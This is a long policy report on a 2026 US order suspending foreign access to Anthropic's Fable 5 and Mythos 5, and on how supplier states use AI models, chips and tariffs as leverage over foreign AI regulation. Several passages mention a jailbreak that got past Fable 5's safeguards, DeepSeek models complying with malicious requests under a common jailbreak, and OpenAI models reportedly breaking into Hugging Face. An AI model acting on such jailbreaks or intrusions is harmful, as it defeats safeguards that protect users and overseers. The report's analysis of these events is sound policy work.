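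*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, considers how the government might defend the order. The government's best argument is probably distillation. A foreign company could ask Fable 5 huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access might gradually give away the technology. The essay counters that skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from finished software, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished software as a deemed export. BIS has also said that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

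Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the authority is at least plausible. The regulations define technology as information "necessary" to develop or use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers might qualify, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. That would justify controlling those answers, but to justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, the factual point on which the two disagreed.

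The order's geographic scope is harder to defend. The regulation concerns military intelligence in a short list of hostile states, while the order applied to all foreigners, including Canadians and Danes. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with such hacking abilities could plausibly interest those states' intelligence services, but calls a licence requirement for every foreigner unprecedented.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian customer that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada and could no longer use Fable 5. The company sued on 23 June, asking a federal judge to set the order aside (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the order seven days later, which would normally leave a court with nothing to suspend. If the case ended there, Commerce did not have to abandon the legal theory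 behind the order.

### Who could start it, and what ended it

Very few people were involved in the decision. A private company reported a flaw, officials took it seriously, one cabinet secretary signed a letter, and the developer complied within hours. The government needed no court order or vote in Congress, and there is no sign that it consulted its allies. The House members asked who in the administration would decide when to restore access and by what criteria, which suggests that even Congress did not know.

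Customers had little protection. Suppliers' contracts usually offer no compensation for a shutdown that the law requires, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that continuity plans did not cover a shutdown in which the supplier has not failed and cannot fix the problem. Some businesses had to work out whether they were using the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients to check sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that might call Fable 5 in the background, especially those that switched to the newest model automatically.

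The order, issued on security grounds, also cut off Britain's AISI while it was evaluating the models. AISI is one of the few foreign bodies able to check them.

The order ended through negotiation. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had found. It works in more than 99% of cases but also interferes with harmless programming work more often. CAISI tested the classifier. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, prompt warnings about serious flaws, and a share of its own computing power for government research.

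In 18 days, Washington got Anthropic to change a safeguard and make a set of promises about future models, concessions that a foreign regulator would welcome. The European Commission had obtained two rounds of written answers from the company by late November, almost four months after its powers began. Washington had a head start because Anthropic had already worked with American testers for nearly two years. But the Commission can threaten Anthropic only with fines and the loss of the European market, while Lutnick had stopped the company from selling its best product to anyone.

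### A real danger and an arbitrary order

The government's defenders can point out that Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at breaking into computers, that Fable 5 is the same model with filters added, and that a credible company had found a way past one of those filters. Officials met Anthropic repeatedly and lifted the controls once it had improved the filters and CAISI had tested them. They also insisted on a cautious release of GPT-5.6, so they weren't singling out one disfavoured company. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe models, though through a transparent process set out in law.

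The evidence for so drastic a step was weak. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's work, several older or weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models. The government never published its evidence. Anthropic also reports that CAISI judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the filters that the order had treated as inadequate.

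A ban on foreigners is also an odd response to a jailbreak, since Americans can use it too. Lutnick may have chosen the ban because export law was the only tool he had. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that without a federal AI statute, the government has to improvise with export controls and similar powers. Officials may instead have been worried about particular foreigners. Tech Policy Press mentions a report, based on a single source, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Semafor reported that American officials thought Anthropic had given the model to a partner too close to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Either explanation would fit a nationality rule better than the jailbreak does, but neither explains why the order included Fable 5, which anyone could use.

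Anthropic was also already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a risk to the military's supply chain. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. This doesn't show that Lutnick acted out of spite, and the GPT-5.6 limits suggest a wider change of policy, but he published no standard that would let an outsider rule spite out.

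Ted Lieu, one of the four House members who had demanded explanations, and a Republican colleague introduced a bill in July to create a government "kill switch" for AI, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Their bill followed the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. A statute could supply the criteria missing in June, but it might not give foreign users any say.

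### Reactions abroad

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, was due to meet in France three days after the order. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister and a former head of two central banks, spoke about the order on the Sunday before the summit. He compared reliance on a few AI models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis, as The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports. He said "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this", but did not blame Anthropic or Washington. He proposed building and buying from more sources.

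Emmanuel Macron, the French president, was more critical. He welcomed the American government's recognition that frontier models can be dangerous but called its reaction "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He also appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy AI that might be shut off at any moment. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was friendlier. She praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly and said that both sides would gain if Europeans could use the best ones. The Commission was due to receive its enforcement powers over those companies less than seven weeks later.

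Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models. The scheme would restore service to allies but formalise Washington's right to choose them. A government on the list would have to weigh the risk of losing access each time it considered a fine. Lutnick's annex of 26 June, drawn up nine days after the summit ended, named only American institutions, and Semafor found European officials frustrated at having to wait.

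The Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders, while Japan's Sakana AI promoted a model "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, treat these launches as responses to the order, but the order could have affected only their timing and advertising, because training such models takes much longer than a day. The paper also cites a steep rise in the use of Chinese open-weight models since late 2024. Most of that period came before June, so the order can't explain the trend, although it gave customers another reason to adopt these models.

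Trust may take longer to restore than the service. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. AI would be harder to duplicate because models, unlike satellite networks, can become obsolete in a few months.

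### Models, cloud services and chips

A supplier state can withhold a model, the cloud service that a customer's other software runs on, or the chips its data centres use, and the effects differ greatly.

| | Hosted model | Cloud service | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until it hurts | Hours | Hours or days | Months or years |
| What the customer keeps | Its own data, and any other model it can reach | Little, if its data and programs are all in one cloud | Every chip already delivered |
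| American legal basis | Export control, in a new and disputed form | Sanctions, which already cover some cloud services to Russia | Export control, in long use |
| Main way round it | Another developer's model or an open-weight one | Moving to another provider | Smuggling, resale and rented computing power |

The June order took effect extremely quickly but did limited damage. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few hospitals or ministries can have depended on it, and Anthropic's previous best public model was still running. Customers lost only the newest model's advantage over the next best. An order covering every model from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have taken no longer to carry out and would have left many organisations without any model they had tested and approved.

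Losing a cloud service can be worse, because the customer may lose its files, email and customer records all at once. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after the suspension. The EU has no cloud company of Microsoft's size, but Microsoft does enough business in Europe to take EU sanctions seriously, even when that means cutting off a customer in India.

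Chips are at the other extreme. If a country replaces its AI chips evenly over four years, an 18-day embargo, as long as the June order, would reduce its stock by a little over 1%, and the country could make up the loss when deliveries resumed. A long embargo would do serious harm and push some buyers towards illegal suppliers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a grey market in chips that is growing faster than officials can contain it.

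Two months before the order, Chatham House suggested that the United States and its partners could also control access to models when people run them. This appeals to a supplier state because nobody can physically smuggle a hosted model, and the developer can see who is using it. But stopping a hosted model also stops the developer's income from it, while a chipmaker facing an embargo can often sell the same chips to somebody else, at least while they are scarce. The June order also locked foreign researchers out of the model they had helped to build. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born, though many will have become citizens or permanent residents and so are not legally foreign.

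### Could a state lose access for enforcing its own rules?

No public evidence suggests that the United States issued the June order to punish a country for regulating AI. Lutnick's letter cited military intelligence, Sacks spoke about a jailbreak, and the press reports of other motives concern China. The order applied to countries with strict AI laws and to countries with none. It also came before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models, so the United States had no European fine or investigation under those rules to retaliate against.

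The order does show what such a punishment could look like. A ban on one country would be easier to carry out than the June order, because a developer can block a country without checking its users' nationality. OpenAI blocked Italy in 2023 using ordinary information about where its customers were. Such a ban would also cost the developer much less, since it would keep its American customers and most of its foreign ones. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement in June partly because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. A ban on one middle-sized country would put less money at risk, though other buyers would notice.

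The second letter is the better model for that kind of pressure. The first shut out everyone, so it gave no foreign government a reason to behave differently from its neighbours. The second letter's annex named the customers allowed access, and Lutnick could add or remove names at any time. If a later version listed foreign ministries and banks, he could delete those of a country that had just fined an American developer, without announcing a new policy.

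The law would offer some protection against retaliation. To use section 744.22 in good faith, officials would have to find a risk that the model would reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia or another listed state, and a fine in Brussels creates no such risk. But the June letter extended that section to the whole world and gave no reasons. A foreign government that suspected retaliation would have trouble proving it, and its first problem would be regaining access to the model.

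In the bargaining model, the episode is better evidence of the size of the possible loss than of its likelihood. Before June, a minister considering a fine on an American developer could assume that Washington would need months to design a response, which would probably be tariffs. That minister now has to allow for losing access to a model the same evening, even though the United States has not yet used this power against a regulator.

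## How supplier states use dependence to weaken or to spread safety rules

The United States has mostly pressed foreign regulators with tariffs rather than by cutting off technology. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened extra tariffs and restrictions on purchases of American chips for countries with digital taxes or regulations that he considered discriminatory. He has followed up the tariff threat many times, but there is no public sign that he has carried out the chip threat against a country for regulating technology companies.

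Most of the rules he objected to concerned tax, competition or online content. No regulator has yet imposed a fine for an unsafe AI model, so his objections are only indirect evidence of how Washington would react to such a fine.

### Tariffs, taxes and fines

Canada gave way fastest. On 27 June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's 3% tax on the Canadian revenue of large digital companies, most of them American. Ottawa dropped the tax two days later, one day before the first payments were due. Trump's pressure almost certainly caused this, because the government had defended the tax for years and said it was withdrawing it to restart the talks. Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, so it was badly placed to hold out. It gained little from the concession, as Trump raised his tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35% on 1 August.

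The EU, which sends about a fifth of its exports to the United States, has been harder to persuade. In November 2025 Lutnick offered it a "cool steel and aluminum" agreement if it rolled back its technology rules. The United States was then charging a 50% tariff on both metals. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, replied that the rules were "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). Euronews (2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission was willing to discuss the rules but not to change them. In October Washington was still giving the same warning about steel, now over the Digital Markets Act, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

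The Commission also kept fining American companies, though not always on schedule. In September 2025 it postponed a €2.95bn fine on Google, reportedly because its trade commissioner objected, and imposed it four days later. On 23 July 2026 it fined Google another €890m under the Digital Markets Act. Trump announced a trade investigation the next day and said the United States was not a "piggybank" for Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). The July fine was about 0.25% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, while the law allows up to 10%. The Commission might have kept the fine low because it feared Washington, or because it was being cautious in applying a new law.

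Trump's investigation relies on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against countries whose practices the United States finds unreasonable or discriminatory. Section 301 has become more important since the Supreme Court struck down his largest tariffs. Six weeks before Trump's announcement, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, set out how to use the law against the Digital Markets Act.

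The tariffs may hit exporters with no connection to the dispute, according to Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant quoted by 冯 (2026) in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*. In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine because France taxes American digital companies. A minister who wants to fine an AI developer may therefore meet the strongest opposition from winemakers and steelworkers at home. Washington has also considered more direct targets. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office named Mistral, the French AI developer, among European companies that had enjoyed free access to the American market, and warned that American law allowed fees or restrictions on foreign services. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists Mistral beside SAP and DHL.

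Section 301 is slower than a tariff announced on social media because officials must investigate first. The case against Brazil took almost eleven months to reach the *Notice of Determination in Brazil 301 Investigation* (2026), which found in June 2026 that some Brazilian practices justified American action. The investigation covered digital trade, electronic payments, ethanol, corruption and deforestation, so any Brazilian concession would be hard to attribute to the digital complaints alone.

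South Korea is under similar pressure. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, told Congress in April 2026 that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea, Australia and the EU, according to The Korea Times (2026). South Korea had promised in a joint statement with the US the previous November that its platform rules would not discriminate against American companies. But American pressure probably doesn't explain the tiny fines in South Korea's AI law, because parliament passed the law before Trump returned to office.

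Washington has also punished individuals. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had told Sam Altman that the AI Act was not open to bargaining. The other four worked for groups campaigning against online hate and disinformation. The Commission condemned the bans and did not stop enforcing its rules. A month later it opened an investigation into Grok under its online content law. The bans may still make individual officials more cautious, especially those who hope to work or study in America later, but outsiders could not easily detect that.

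### Whether Washington delayed the AI Act

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, after the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. The duties were due to apply from August 2026. Most now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from August 2028.

European companies had lobbied hard for this. In July 2025 more than 40 of them, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness has shaped Commission policy, supported a pause for the high-risk rules that September. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were also late.

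American officials wanted looser rules too. A senior EU official told the Financial Times in November 2025 that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration about changes to the Act. Eunews (2025) wrote that the Commission's package already "winks at US multinationals". But the package came out the week before Lutnick made his steel offer in Brussels, so it can't have been a response to that offer. Nor did the package satisfy him.

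The parts of the Act that the EU did not postpone are better evidence of whether Washington controlled the timetable. These rules, on general-purpose models, fall mainly on American developers. The American mission to the EU had criticised the draft Code of Practice for those developers in April 2025, and the European companies' letter had asked for a pause on these rules as well. Developers' duties nevertheless began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on schedule a year later (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The postponed rules fall more heavily on European banks, employers and manufacturers. If Washington had controlled the timetable, the EU would probably have postponed the rules for American developers instead.

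The standards' lateness fits the pattern better than either group's lobbying does. The Code of Practice was ready by July 2025 and gave model developers a way to comply, while companies with high-risk systems had nothing equivalent. Domestic lobbying then made a delay popular, and American pressure probably made it easier for governments to agree to one. The package did include one concession useful to American developers, which was extra time to start watermarking the output of existing systems.

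Pressure could also discourage new laws, which would be much harder to see. According to a New York Times article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided by late September whether to strengthen AI regulation, partly because of the economic and geopolitical drawbacks of acting alone. The Commission also dropped a planned law on liability for AI damage in February 2025, the same week that the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation at a summit in Paris. Its stated reason was that the member states and Parliament were unlikely to agree on the law. Thomas, in *EU To Dilute Digital Act Despite Tough Words*, reported that in November 2025 officials expected the Commission to keep trying to calm American concerns about its competition and content laws, whatever Ribera said in public.

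### Opposition to international oversight

At the United Nations in September 2026, the American demand was broader but came with no specific penalty. Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). The same day, about 20 countries warned in a statement that frontier models pose serious risks. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach dangerous levels of ability (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

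Trump's speech seems to have changed little in Brussels. Virkkunen said soon afterwards that the EU would keep enforcing its rules and seeking a global agreement. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, supported joint work on safety but suggested that his government was not taking a leading role. He might have been deferring to Washington, or simply stating a fact, since Finland and Norway had led the initiative.

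The absence of the United States matters more than what Trump said, because an international body could set standards without it but could not verify much at OpenAI or Anthropic if the US government told them not to cooperate. China did not support the call either (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

Earlier that month, Trump had boasted on social media of his administration's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, so he was not rejecting government power over AI as such. If he or a successor wanted to use that power for safety, exports would be an effective way to do so because nearly every middle power needs American chips or models.

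### The AI diffusion rule

A supplier state can refuse to sell unless the buyer accepts safety or security conditions. Safety conditions reduce the chance that a model does harm through misuse or by escaping its developer's control. Security conditions keep chips and models away from thieves and smugglers. The two overlap because a thief can strip out a model's safeguards, but security conditions alone don't make a model safe, since a company can protect a dangerous model from theft and still sell it.

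The most ambitious scheme of this kind was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which Joe Biden's administration published in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and ten EU members, could buy advanced chips with few limits.
- Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically none.
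- All other countries, among them Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates, got a ration of about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. A government could double this by aligning its technology security and some other policies with Washington's.

Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year did not count towards the ration. A company could also exceed the ration by qualifying as a trusted operator, which required meeting American standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. A trusted company from the top tier could build in the middle tier if it kept at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States.

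The rule separately required companies to get a licence before exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies from the top tier had a broad exemption if they met security requirements. Published weights did not need a licence.

California and South Korea use the same 10^26 threshold to impose safety duties. The diffusion rule used it only to determine who could hold a model's weights and how well they had to guard them. The US government could have refused to license a model's export until its developer had tested it for dangerous abilities, and could have required foreign data-centre operators to report serious accidents. Most buyers would have had to agree, because they had nowhere else to get comparable chips. The rule contained neither requirement, so it would have spread security measures but not safety testing.

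The rule also divided the EU by putting 17 of its 27 members in the middle tier, and the Commission protested that the EU was a single market. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

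### Later deals and Pax Silica

The administration then bargained with governments one at a time. During Trump's visit to the Gulf that month, the United Arab Emirates agreed to host a very large data-centre campus for American companies, invest in data centres in the United States and align its security rules with American ones. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two state-backed companies, the Emirates' G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. The published terms dealt with keeping chips from China and bringing investment to America.

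An earlier Gulf deal went slightly further. When Microsoft invested $1.5bn in G42 in 2024, the companies gave the US and UAE governments binding assurances about secure and responsible AI development, while G42 was removing Chinese equipment from its systems. "Responsible" could cover safety testing, but the companies did not publish the full agreement, so a regulator elsewhere couldn't copy it or check whether G42 complied.

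Pax Silica is an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips, computing power and models. It has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in late June 2026 after France dropped its opposition, according to Brookings. A draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, said members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter seems aimed at a rival Chinese organisation, but Brookings notes that it never names China and is worded broadly enough to cover projects unconnected with Beijing. If Japan, South Korea and the EU set up a body to inspect American models, the restriction might well apply to it. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

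| Measure | Main conditions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule: rations | Limits on chips by country and on where companies build | Keeping most computing power in allied countries and away from China |
| AI diffusion rule: data centres and weights | Protection against theft, and licences for the largest closed models | Security, with some benefit to safety |
| Gulf chip deals of 2025 | No diversion to China, security reporting, investment in America | Security, rivalry with China and trade |
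| Pax Silica | Supply-chain cooperation, perhaps with no rival memberships | Supply security and rivalry with China |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary review of models before release | Safety and American national security |

### Reviews before release

The last measure in the table comes closest to a safety condition. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a government review of the most advanced models before release but ruled out compulsory licences. At the end of September, the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House pledge to keep their AI under control. The pledge has no legal force, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

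A developer would be unwise to treat the review as entirely optional, because Lutnick took two of Anthropic's models off the market ten days after the order. The review can also benefit foreign users without any effort on their part. If American testers find a way past a model's safeguards and the developer fixes it, the fix normally reaches users abroad too, such as a hospital in Denmark. This resembles the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread because companies apply them worldwide, but the US can also stop exports.

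The Danish government has no say in what the testers look for, though. American officials have concentrated on hacking and national security, and have less reason to check how well safeguards work in Danish or whether a model is fit for a Danish hospital. They may also find it useful to keep a weakness secret for a while, as intelligence agencies sometimes do with software flaws. Denmark would then know that a model had passed a review but not what the review had found. AISI's exclusion in September showed that even a close partner might have to wait until American testers had finished.

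### Chips that report their location or workload

Conditions on chips are hard to enforce after delivery. An American official can ask a company in Malaysia whether it still has the chips it bought, but has to send an inspector to be sure. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location.

One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 400 km away. If a smuggler moved a chip from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 38 milliseconds. The smuggler could delay the reply to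 make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer without extracting the key and using it on a machine in Singapore. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install.

Regulators might be able to tell whether a chip is being used safely from its workload, but not from its location. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed that chips used for large training runs should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model being trained. An inspector could later take the developer's training records, repeat small parts of the run and check that the results matched the fingerprints. This could strengthen European enforcement, which is weak because the AI Office depends on developers to report how much computing they used. The method would need chips that a developer could not secretly alter, and inspectors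 with access to the records.

Dependent states have good reasons to refuse both features if the reports go only to Washington. Workload data might reveal what a country's armed forces or leading companies are working on. Hackers could also attack any remote connection, and buyers may worry that the manufacturer could use it to switch the chip off. With that ability, a chip embargo could take effect almost as fast as withdrawing a hosted model.

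China has already raised this objection. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any and argued that a kill switch would help hackers. Middle powers may be more willing than China to accept location checks, especially if their engineers can examine the software and their regulators receive the reports. But buyers who object to the terms would have few alternatives.

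### China as a supplier state

China's most important AI export to middle powers is probably its open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi. They are close to the frontier and cost very little to obtain, which gives a middle power less commercial reason to spend heavily on its own general-purpose model, as Brookings points out. China also sells cloud services and some chips, and refines most of the world's rare earths, which chip factories and their suppliers need.

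Beijing can stop exporting new models and chips, or close hosted services to foreign customers, but it cannot recall published weights. It has shown it is willing to use such powers. In October 2025 it announced that some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths would need licences, and that it would review those used in advanced chips case by case. It suspended the rules a month later as part of a truce with Washington. Beijing's reach evidently extends to the technology of companies that have moved abroad. In January 2026 its commerce ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based maker of AI agents with Chinese founders, complied with Chinese technology export law.

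Chinese models also carry some Chinese rules abroad, because developers train them to satisfy censors at home and often publish the same weights for everyone. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often than American models did. It also found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI is part of the US government, a rival of China's, and the models are now old, but anyone with the weights can repeat the tests. On that evidence, China spread its rules on political speech but not strong safeguards.

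China expresses more support for international safety rules than the United States does. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk in 2023 and published a plan for global AI governance in July 2025 that called for cooperation on safety. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, the apparent target of the State Department's letter, with 29 founding members. But two months later it did not join the call at the UN for binding measures. A promise to cooperate commits China to little until foreign inspectors can visit its laboratories, which it has not offered in these statements.

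Competition between the two suppliers could weaken safety conditions. If the United States required buyers to accept safety inspections and China didn't, some buyers would choose Chinese technology. This is not yet much of a problem for chips, because Huawei's output is small, but it is for models, because a customer who dislikes American terms can download a Chinese model the same day. Governments may also try to deal with both sides, as Kazakhstan did by joining Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation.

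### One dominant supplier

Safety rules might therefore spread more easily if a single state dominated supply. In an earlier example, a developer would not adopt a safeguard that cost it $700m a year worldwide to keep a national market worth $500m. It would adopt the safeguard if its home government made it a condition of all foreign sales and those sales brought in $5bn a year in profit. The government could also impose the condition on all its developers at once, so none would lose customers to a less careful domestic competitor. Middle powers would get safer models without fining anybody or risking a tariff. They might also find it easier to persuade one government than to get 20 to coordinate their laws.

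The argument is strongest for chips. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so a condition attached to them would reach nearly every large developer outside China, including any that moved to avoid regulation. But the argument holds only as long as the dominant state wants safety.

US policy on AI regulation has been inconsistent. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The diffusion rule lasted four months. Trump's administration then told other countries they were regulating AI too much, but in June 2026 it decided which companies could use OpenAI's newest model. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry wished for a return to Biden-style regulation.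 Policy may shift again now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. According to Uuk, von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss global AI governance with them, although she expects it to take time.

An act of Congress would last longer than an executive order, but it would still serve American interests first, and a president might waive its conditions for a government that offered a good enough trade deal. Middle powers can copy a supplier's conditions into their own law while those conditions are in force, but this protects them only in part. Poland, for example, could have adopted the diffusion rule's security standards for data centres and kept them after May 2025, because the buildings are in Poland, but it could not have kept an American rule on model weights in force at a laboratory in San Francisco.

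## Whether control of chip inputs gives middle powers leverage

Buyers accept American export conditions because they need American AI chips, but no American company can make those chips without help from abroad. Making Nvidia's chips requires Dutch machines, German mirrors, Japanese chemicals, South Korean memory and Taiwanese factories. The government of any of these countries could block the supply of something that American developers need. Most writers on the subject have asked whether threatening to do so would protect a country's access to AI, but using the threat to make a developer follow a safety rule is harder.

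### What a refusal would stop, and when

The timings below are rough and assume that customers have not stockpiled.

| Supplier | What a refusal would stop | When chip output would fall | Main exposure to an American reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (ASML) | New EUV machines, and service for installed ones | A year or more for new machines, perhaps months for service | American parts and research sites, tariffs |
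| Germany (Zeiss, Trumpf) | ASML's production of new machines | Later still | Tariffs on cars and machinery |
| Japan (photoresist, factory tools) | Processing of new wafers | Weeks to months | Tariffs, defence |
| South Korea (HBM) | Assembly of most new AI chips | Weeks to months | American licences for its factories in China, defence |
| Taiwan (TSMC) | Nearly all new AI chips | Weeks to months | Arms supplies |

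ASML, the Dutch maker of EUV machines, has the clearest monopoly. Each machine makes light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser, then reflects it off mirrors that only Zeiss can produce. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, puts the starting price at about $220m. But if the Dutch government stopped exports, the machines already in Taiwan, South Korea and America would keep printing chips, and the first factories to suffer would be those still under construction.

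Withdrawing service would be quicker. ASML keeps engineers at its customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts think China's advanced machines would all stop within a year without this help. The article casts doubt on that, because most of the engineers servicing machines in China are Chinese and could stay on at a higher salary. Spare parts would be the bigger problem. Factories in Taiwan or Arizona could also try to keep their engineers this way, but nobody has tested how long an EUV machine lasts without its maker's support.

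Memory would run short sooner because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is already scarce. Chipmakers are unlikely to have much in reserve, and Micron could not fill the gap if the two South Korean producers stopped selling. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern, and nearly all of the kind EUV machines need. Photoresist spoils within months, so a factory can't store several years' supply. Taiwan, if it counts as a middle power, could hurt American developers as fast as anyone, but it is the least likely to try because it relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion.

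A halt in supply would leave developers with the chips they already had, so the damage would depend on how fast they were expanding. A developer that had planned to double its computing power in a year would have half the planned amount after a twelve-month halt. A middle power that lost access to a hosted model in retaliation would be affected the same day.

Most of the threats, if carried out, would also hurt someone other than the intended target first. A Dutch embargo aimed at Anthropic would first hurt TSMC, and a German one would first hurt ASML.

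### American rules that follow the parts

Under the foreign direct product rule, the US Commerce Department can control Dutch machines made with American technology. A companion rule covers foreign products that contain American parts. It normally exempts products in which those parts make up only a small share of the value, but for some lithography machines the department has set the threshold at zero, so any American part brings the machine under the rule.

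ASML could hardly avoid either rule, because its subsidiary Cymer builds the EUV light source in San Diego. ASML also has a large research site in Connecticut and makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy.

Congress is considering a broader version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would cover any chipmaking tool containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, which is practically every tool. Allies would have 150 days, with one possible extension of 90, to match American controls on sales to China. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. The bill would also bar companies from servicing machines in China's advanced factories. ChinaTalk notes that companies that disobeyed could face fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology.

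All of this helps the United States forbid a sale, but not force one. If the Dutch government refused to let ASML ship machines to TSMC, no US export rule could compel the shipment. Washington could cut off Cymer's light sources, but then ASML couldn't build EUV machines for anyone, and the shortage would get worse. The United States would do better to retaliate with tariffs or by withdrawing a hosted model.

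### The US-Dutch talks of 2022–24

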